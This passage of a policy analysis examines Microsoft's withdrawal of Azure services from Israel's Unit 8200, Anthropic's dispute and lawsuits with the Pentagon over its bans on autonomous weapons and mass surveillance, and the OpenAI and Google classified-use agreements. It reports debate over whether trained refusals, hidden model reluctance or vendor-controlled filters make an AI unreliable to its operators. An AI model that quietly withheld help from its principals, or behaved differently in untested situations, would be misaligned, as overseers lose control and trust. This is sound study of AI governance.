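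The Guardian and its partners published their investigation on August 6, and Microsoft announced the second review nine days later. Its executives had to consider whether staff in Israel had concealed information during the first one. IHRB thinks the first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed people had disclosed the least to it. If so, the unit's close working relationship with Microsoft made the limit harder to enforce, because the employees best placed to notice a breach were also closest to the customer. Some had previously served in Unit 8200.

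### What Microsoft could see

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the decision to employees on September 25. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) said that the company had searched its own business records and found that the Israeli Ministry of Defense was using Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. He said that Microsoft had not looked at any of the ministry's files, because it promises customers privacy. Internal data also linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).

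Microsoft could know who the customer was, how much storage it rented and what it wrote when asking for more, all without looking at the stored data. It might still need somebody else to tell it what the data contained. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company couldn't obtain without breaking its privacy promise.

Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and AI code of conduct are ordinary commercial terms that apply to all its customers. In May, Microsoft summarised them as forbidding uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law prohibits. In August, it said its standard terms ruled out the kind of storage the Guardian had described. Microsoft interpreted the terms itself, though it gave the ministry a chance to show its use complied.

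Microsoft could also enforce them without the customer's help, because the services ran in its own data centres. The company acknowledged in May that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers. If the unit had kept the archive on its own machines, Microsoft couldn't have checked storage records or cut off the storage.

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance doesn't appear to have eroded. By the company's account, the ban was decades old, and Microsoft still interpreted and enforced it after the unit had embedded Azure in its operations. However, the ban hadn't stopped the unit from building the archive, and Microsoft enforced it only after journalists had described the archive in detail.

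### What Microsoft left running

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but hasn't published a list of them. The rest of its business with the ministry continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report from June 2026, says the company still supplies software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel against cyberattacks.

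These remaining services probably matter more to the Israeli military than the disabled ones. Dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) describes a long relationship that also covers office systems, security and programming tools. Microsoft had found no breach in that wider business, so continuing it was consistent with its terms. The case therefore doesn't show whether Microsoft would have enforced the ban if that had meant shutting down systems used across the whole army.

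### How fast the data moved

The Guardian's sources said that the archive of calls held as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the unit apparently moved it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the investigation's publication, according to a passage quoted by IMI (2025), a German research institute. The move came before Microsoft's decision, and probably before Microsoft announced its second review. The sources also said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, according to *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented.

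Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week means sending about 13 gigabytes every second. A well-equipped customer can do this, but it would be easier with a copy already stored elsewhere. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data before it lost access and had lost no information, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. The officials had a reason to play down the damage. The army had also claimed in August that Microsoft wasn't storing or processing its data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records.

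The speed of the transfer suggests that the recordings were easy to move, at least for a customer with this much money and technical skill. Audio files work the same way on any company's servers. Replacing the customised system around them would take longer, because the unit would have to reconnect its search tools, set up new access controls and find substitutes for Microsoft's AI services. Israel Hayom expected the change to take time and effort and perhaps make the unit less efficient for a while, but not to paralyse it. Nobody has reported how long it took before analysts could search the calls as easily as before.

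Other customers may find it harder to leave. The UK's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft had reduced the fees for switching cloud suppliers but still needed to do more, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 8,000 terabytes are therefore little help in estimating what it would cost an ordinary hospital or ministry to move its applications.

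### Shallow dependence or public exposure

Microsoft may have withdrawn the services because the unit didn't depend on them very much. Cutting off a customer that can go elsewhere causes limited disruption, so the customer has less reason to fight back. If the unit had been unable to move its archive, the withdrawal would have shut down a military intelligence system during a war, and Israel would presumably have resisted much harder.

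This case complicates the simple hold-up theory, in which lock-in helps a supplier keep a restriction because the customer can't credibly threaten to leave. The theory applies while the two sides are negotiating the contract. Once the customer has broken the restriction, the supplier has to decide whether to withdraw the service, and lock-in makes withdrawal more damaging. A supplier might therefore refuse to remove a ban from the contract but hesitate to enforce it.

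The decision had mild consequences, which is consistent with the unit depending little on Microsoft. By late September, the unit had apparently moved the recordings off Microsoft's cloud more than a month earlier, so Microsoft was disabling services that the unit had already partly abandoned. But low dependence doesn't explain why Microsoft acted in September after finding nothing wrong in May, since the unit could presumably have moved its data in May too.

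Public exposure explains the timing better. Microsoft had already faced months of protests and a request from investors, but hadn't disabled anything in response. The investors' shares were worth $80 million, a tiny part of the company, so they could embarrass Microsoft but not outvote its management. In August, the Guardian published specific allegations supported by leaked documents. Microsoft would then have found it much harder to repeat that it had seen no evidence, especially as its own records could contain some.

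The protests also intensified in August, when workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the company's headquarters. Protesters later occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. It still disabled the services a few weeks later, which suggests that it objected to the protesters' methods but couldn't dismiss their complaint.

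Smith's account instead treats the Guardian as a source of information. It implies that Microsoft was always willing to enforce its terms but hadn't known that the unit was breaking them. This is probably partly true, because the first review asked mainly about harm in Gaza and some staff may have withheld what they knew. But Microsoft could have checked at any time how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The Guardian's report showed Microsoft where to look and put pressure on it to do so.

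Microsoft risked little revenue by withdrawing the services. Even hundreds of millions of dollars over five years is a small amount for a company of its size, and Israel's defence ministry is a far smaller customer than the US federal agencies that rely on its software. Microsoft's large research centres in Israel could have given the government some leverage, but there is no sign that Israel threatened the centres.

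The best explanation is that exposure made Microsoft act, and that the company had little to lose by acting because the unit could leave and accounted for a small share of its revenue. A single case can't show whether the same exposure would have made Microsoft act against a customer that was harder to cut off or more important to the company.

It is also unclear whether the restriction protected the people it was meant to protect. If the unit moved the calls to Amazon or to its own servers, it could have kept searching them. Microsoft's final report mentions the reported plan to use a competing cloud. The decision satisfied the principle Smith had stated, which was a limit on what Microsoft supplies, but it may have changed only which company stored the Palestinians' calls.

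### Developments in 2026

In October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* pressed Microsoft to do more than suspend some of the services. Microsoft closed its inquiry on June 4, 2026, without changing its findings. It had promised to publish the facts, but its final report contains little about the surveillance that Smith hadn't already told employees. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that the report didn't mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

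Microsoft also announced that it will examine national security contracts more carefully before signing them and periodically review how its policies apply when a project or a conflict changes. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously. The company is reconsidering how it manages staff with foreign security clearances, which may help if those clearances discourage employees from telling headquarters what a customer is doing.

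The earlier contract review could make the biggest difference, because Microsoft can refuse a project before either side has invested in it. But none of the announced changes lets the company inspect a customer's files. A contract could give Microsoft more power to monitor use, though customers with secrets to protect would probably resist. Without that power, Microsoft still needs employees, journalists or other outsiders to report uses that its business records don't show.

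KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that in August 2026, a year after the encampment, its organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military. On December 7, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the campaign group Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over a different Israeli system. They say Microsoft's Dutch servers support Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for permits to work, get medical care or visit family. According to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), the complaint says that permit holders must confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their location.

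The groups also say that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, though they haven't shown that anyone uses them that way. Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It also said that all customers must follow its terms, but that for data protection reasons it doesn't monitor what they run on its cloud. The groups' evidence came from internal Microsoft records supplied by a whistleblower.

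## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because the unit's archive sat in Microsoft's own data centres. Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, which forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a national security risk and ordered Claude out of its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

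### How the restrictions changed

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out most of the dates, using facts that neither side disputed.

| Date | Restrictions on military use |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms |
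| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In the talks that follow, Anthropic agrees to drop most of them |
| January 2026 | The policy for military work has fewer restrictions than the commercial policy |
| February 26, 2026 | Anthropic publicly refuses to drop the last two |

Every version of the military policy contained those two bans. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Lin didn't list what it had allowed in 2024, so it is unclear from her order whether Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations from the start or only later. But she wrote that Anthropic's preferred restrictions had been the status quo for two years, which suggests that the policy was fairly stable until the Pentagon asked for changes.

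The Pentagon knew about the bans as it expanded its use of Claude. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the bans when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The new clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until March 4.

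### What Anthropic could enforce

Anthropic couldn't monitor or control a deployed model. If an officer had broken the contract by using Claude to track Americans, the company would have known only if somebody reported it.

The Pentagon held it against Anthropic that the company had asked about a military use of Claude, even though both sides read the contract as permitting that use. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company raised concerns with Palantir about the role its technology had played. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested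 that the episode was a misunderstanding. It took no action to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael also thought the contract clearly permitted it.

The two sides also disagreed about who would decide on exceptions. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He took this as a demand for a role in military decisions. Lin described it as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions could be accurate, because offering to waive a ban case by case is flexible, but a commander with minutes to act would still have to find somebody at Anthropic who could approve the request.

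Training gave Anthropic a different kind of control. According to the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), refusals trained into Claude stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, and to follow broad principles, such as respect for privacy, which might lead it to refuse some surveillance work. But training is a poor way to enforce the usage policy, because the model may receive only a list of names and phone records, which often doesn't show whether the user is investigating a spy ring or watching a whole town.

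### The ultimatum

Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency.

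Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires.

The two threats imply opposite views of how much the Pentagon needed Claude. A customer with many good alternatives has no reason to compel a supplier to stay. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests that Hegseth was unsure whether the military could manage without Anthropic, even though he talked about other suppliers.

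Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no law allowed this ban on contractors.

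Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here", apparently attaching new contract wording. That same day, Anthropic received the letter declaring it a security risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny gives March 6.

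### How dependent the Pentagon was

The phase-out is some of the best evidence of lock-in, because the same presidential order applied to agencies that had integrated Claude to very different degrees. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. The Pentagon gave itself about six months.

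The civilian agencies may have lost more than their speed in blocking the chatbot suggests, because blocking it is easier than replacing the work it did. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it didn't have a clear idea of how much it depended on the chatbot. Still, none of these agencies asked for six months to make the switch.

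Trade associations told Lin that some of the contractors they represented would have to redesign products they sold to the government. They also said companies didn't know which rules applied if they had used Claude to make something the military had bought. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, although its contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year.

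It is unclear when the military stopped using Claude. Trump's six-month period ended on August 27, and the 180-day period ended in the first days of September. By Michael's count, the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified work, and it expected to finish by October, though the last 10% may well have been the hardest to move. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the others were removing one.

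These facts suggest moderate lock-in. Leaving was difficult enough to take months and to make Hegseth consider compelling Anthropic, but the Pentagon still went ahead in wartime. The Pentagon may also have hoped that punishing one supplier would make the others more cooperative. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

Anthropic depended less on the Pentagon as a customer than on the government's goodwill. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown anyway, but Lin had temporarily blocked the sanctions by then, so the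 growth is weak evidence of what they would have cost.

### The Pentagon's case

The military's first argument was that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officers they appoint have the authority to decide how to fight, within laws that Congress makes and courts apply. A private company does not answer to the people those decisions affect. If each supplier added its own limits, the military might have to consult a computer company, an engine maker and a satellite operator before a mission, and any of them could refuse for its own reasons.

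Dependence strengthens this argument. A restriction on a tool that nobody relies on is a minor nuisance, but once officers plan around the tool, a disagreement about what the restriction means could interrupt an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeal.

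The military also worried that tests might miss a model's reluctance to help if it appeared only in unusual circumstances, such as a combat decision that no tester had thought to simulate. Nobody can fully inspect a large language model. The Pentagon would need new versions to keep up with other countries, and each would reflect Anthropic's training choices.

Some critics who didn't want to loosen limits on surveillance also disliked the way Anthropic set them. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the practice "reverse regulation" because a private firm dictates how public institutions may use a technology. The article accepts that such restrictions are legal and common, but argues that questions as basic as privacy and national security call for more hesitation. A company can change its policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind its competitors.

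### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets and fire without human control. A model that misreads one document in a thousand may still be useful for paperwork, but the same error rate would be disastrous in an autonomous weapon, because nobody could correct the mistake before people died. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, so it had reason to think it knew the model's weaknesses better than its customers did.

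I find Anthropic's argument about surveillance the stronger of the two. Anthropic thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". When analysts had to read everything themselves, they could follow only a few people. If officials may lawfully hold travel records, public posts and purchased location data, a model could combine them into a daily record of almost everyone's life without breaking the rules for any source. A promise to obey the law therefore protects people less than it used to. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

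Amodei denied that the company wanted to run military operations. He said it had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the terms didn't suit it. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, similarly told the appeals court in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could stop buying it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

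The Pentagon had the right to refuse a product with limits it disliked, and Anthropic never disputed this. But the argument about authority doesn't justify forcing a company to sell the product without those limits, or punishing it for declining. The critics of reverse regulation are right that Congress would be a better source of rules on surveillance, but Congress hadn't written them, and a supplier had to decide what to sell in the meantime.

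Anthropic's argument that the military could buy something else was weaker in February 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because switching had become harder. But its offer to help with the transition dealt with much of that problem. A six-month handover on agreed terms would have given the military roughly what it got in the end, without two lawsuits.

### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged each designation separately on March 9 because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit sole power to review decisions under one of the laws.

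| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
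| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term caused the exclusion |
| Fair procedure | The government should have given notice first | Notice afterwards was enough |

In California, Lin suspended the sanctions against Anthropic on March 26, but her order didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the three judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to change its terms. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC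 v. United States Department of War*.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Lin's reading of the first law depended on the word "adversary". Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared hostile groups would hide malicious code in military equipment. A company that openly states its terms and argues about them is doing something quite different. Lin thought that under the Pentagon's reading, any computer supplier that bargained stubbornly could become a potential enemy of the United States.

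By then the government had also abandoned its main technical claim. Michael had written a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government didn't challenge Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't reach a deployed model. It argued instead that a future model might contain something harmful, but the government itself decided which models to deploy and tested each one first. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument.

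The law required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He told Congress that none was available but did not discuss any. One obvious option was to end the contract in the ordinary way, with the help Anthropic had offered.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The private negotiations had stayed polite, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers covered the dispute.

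### The September ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit ruling. The 2018 law does not require the person to be an adversary. Katsas read "manipulate" to cover any deliberate shaping of a product that could stop it from working as the customer wants. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

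On this view, Anthropic trains refusals into Claude. Katsas accepted that the company had no remote switch, but answered that the Pentagon couldn't rely on AI systems that stayed "trapped in amber". It would need new models, and Anthropic would shape each of them. Lin had looked mainly at the model already on the military's network, over which Anthropic had no control, while Katsas looked at the whole relationship, in which the customer has to keep returning to Anthropic for new models.

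Katsas's point about new versions accurately describes one form of dependence. But every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon will need new versions from all of them. If that is enough to create a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer. Katsas also relied on other facts, including the dispute over the overseas operation. He said the dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform, although Anthropic had already said that it didn't object.

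Katsas also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic advance notice, but Katsas concluded that earlier notice would have made no difference. The Pentagon sent its evidence on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind.

He reached the opposite conclusion from Lin on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by offering it more work. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and negotiations continued afterward. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term.

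The timing can't settle which judge was right, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. Michael's memo supports Lin, and the Pentagon's patience before February supports Katsas. The answer matters to other developers because a company might be able to keep its restrictions by refusing quietly if publicity caused the punishment, but not if the refusal itself did.

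The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic can therefore be right under one law and wrong under the other, and the second designation is enough to keep Claude out.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson joined the April order that left the designation in place, but at the May hearing she called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She dissented in September, and Bot Mutiny quotes her argument that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. The law lists it with sabotage and malicious functions, so she thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts. By the same logic, a museum rule against anyone who might "slash, scratch or otherwise alter" a painting doesn't seem aimed at a restorer who openly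 cleans it.

Henderson concluded that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She didn't need to decide the free speech claim because, on her reading, Hegseth had no power to make the designation. Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly says she argued that Anthropic fit the definition.

She also argued that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A restriction negotiated before the Pentagon depends on a developer's model would be exposed to the same threat as one in an embedded system. The majority's reading thus gives the government a way to pressure suppliers that has little to do with lock-in.

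Henderson's reading seems better to me. The majority's version makes the list of hostile acts nearly pointless, since openly agreed limits on a product would also count. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a computer industry trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

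### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA Director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

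The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force until the court acts.

### Whether dependence caused the loosening

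The three-point test shows how far apart the two sides were by February 2026.

| | What is forbidden | Who interprets it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in January 2026 | Autonomous killing, mass surveillance of Americans and some other uses | Unsettled, with each side taking its own view | Anthropic, through its contracts with partners |
| What Anthropic would accept | Little beyond the two bans | Anthropic would rule on exceptions, by Michael's account | The same |
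| What the Pentagon demanded | Only what the law forbids | Government lawyers, at least at first | Courts and Congress |

Anthropic's power to enforce the policy was weak from the moment the model ran on the military's network, so it could hardly weaken further. The Pentagon tried to take over interpreting the policy and failed. The only clear change was to the restrictions themselves. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them, but the two bans it cared about most remained.

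Whether the looser policy for military work counts as erosion depends on when Anthropic loosened it. If Anthropic made the exceptions at the start, it was designing a product for a new customer. If it began allowing offensive cyber operations after agencies had embedded Claude, the limit did erode, but the agencies' dependence is only one of many possible causes.

The concession during the talks is a stronger candidate, because it came after more than a year of military use. But the Pentagon asked for it while discussing a new platform that other developers also wanted to supply. Hegseth's January order then put the same term into every AI contract. Competition and political will can therefore explain the concession without any lock-in on the Pentagon's side.

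Anthropic's own investments may have mattered more. Its security clearance and special models would lose much of their value if the Pentagon left, so the company had a reason to compromise that it wouldn't have had in 2023. This would be hold-up by the customer, as with the printing press. But nobody has shown that Anthropic compromised for this reason, and it might have considered most of the restrictions it dropped unimportant.

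Dependence had a clearer effect on what happened after the refusal. If the Pentagon had only been considering Claude in February 2026, Anthropic would have lost a sale by refusing. Because officers were already using the model in operations, Michael could present a disagreement about terms as a danger to troops, and Hegseth could consider forcing the company to keep supplying it. Lock-in gave the government more reason to punish Anthropic for keeping the last two restrictions, but it didn't make the company give them up.

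The Pentagon did not get an unrestricted Claude by punishing Anthropic. If the Pentagon got unrestricted use of any model, it was from other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Whether Americans are any safer from mass surveillance depends on what those suppliers agreed to.

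## The OpenAI and Google agreements for classified use

OpenAI and Google both let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026, the day the government moved to exclude Anthropic, and Google followed in late April. Both companies say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human control. OpenAI says it still controls the filters that could block such uses, but Google has reportedly promised to help change its filters when the government asks.

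### Bans that both companies dropped earlier

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use of its models, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that the company's employees said the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models during the ban through Microsoft, which had a licence to sell them on Azure under different policies.

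Google's ban grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help find targets. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website.

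Both bans ended before the Pentagon had much chance to depend on either company's current models. The Pentagon's AI office announced its first awards to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, in July 2025, 18 months after OpenAI dropped its ban and five months after Google did (CDAO, 2025). Some military staff may have grown used to OpenAI's models through Azure, but OpenAI's ban wasn't stopping them, so they had little reason to press for its removal. A company has to drop a ban on military use before it can sell to the military, so competition for a new customer explains these changes better than lock-in does.

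### OpenAI's published terms

The day after the deal, OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and then sets limits, most of which refer to existing laws and military policies.

The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The limit doesn't apply to weapons that no such rule covers. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes the directive and points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

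The Pentagon could rewrite its own directive, but OpenAI says a later change wouldn't loosen the limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published wording only partly supports this, since it cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but elsewhere mentions "applicable" directives with no date, which could mean whichever ones are in force when the model is used. Tying the contract to the 2023 directive also preserves whatever autonomy that directive allows.

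OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The Pentagon can use it only through the cloud, so a drone can't carry a copy. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a weapon over a radio link. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on the contract, its filters and its staff.

The original surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but didn't clearly cover personal data that the government lawfully buys. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new wording on March 2, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new ban expressly covers the use of purchased personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

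The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the new language, which the two sides hadn't formally signed. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Its statement didn't mention purchased data.

OpenAI also says that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". According to the contract document of February 27, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, company engineers will help government staff install and use the system, and may work at military commands. An engineer at a command might notice misuse that nobody at headquarters could see. But the same engineer would also connect the model to the command's work and train its staff, much as Microsoft's consultants did with their free security upgrades. The engineers OpenAI presents as a safeguard therefore probably make the Pentagon more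 dependent on the company.

### What Google reportedly agreed to

Google hasn't published its contract. Most of what the public knows about it comes from The Information, a technology news site. According to The Jerusalem Post, the site cited one person familiar with the matter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that a separate source confirmed the agreement allows "all lawful use". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's AI lab, DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He publicly described the same lack of a veto and promise to modify filters, though he may have drawn on the news report.

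| Term | OpenAI, from its published text | Google, as reported by The Information |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human control |
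| Safety filters | OpenAI runs them and decides on changes | Google helps adjust them at the government's request |
| Power to stop a use | OpenAI may terminate the contract after a breach | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |
| Where the model runs | Cloud only | Classified networks, with no further detail |

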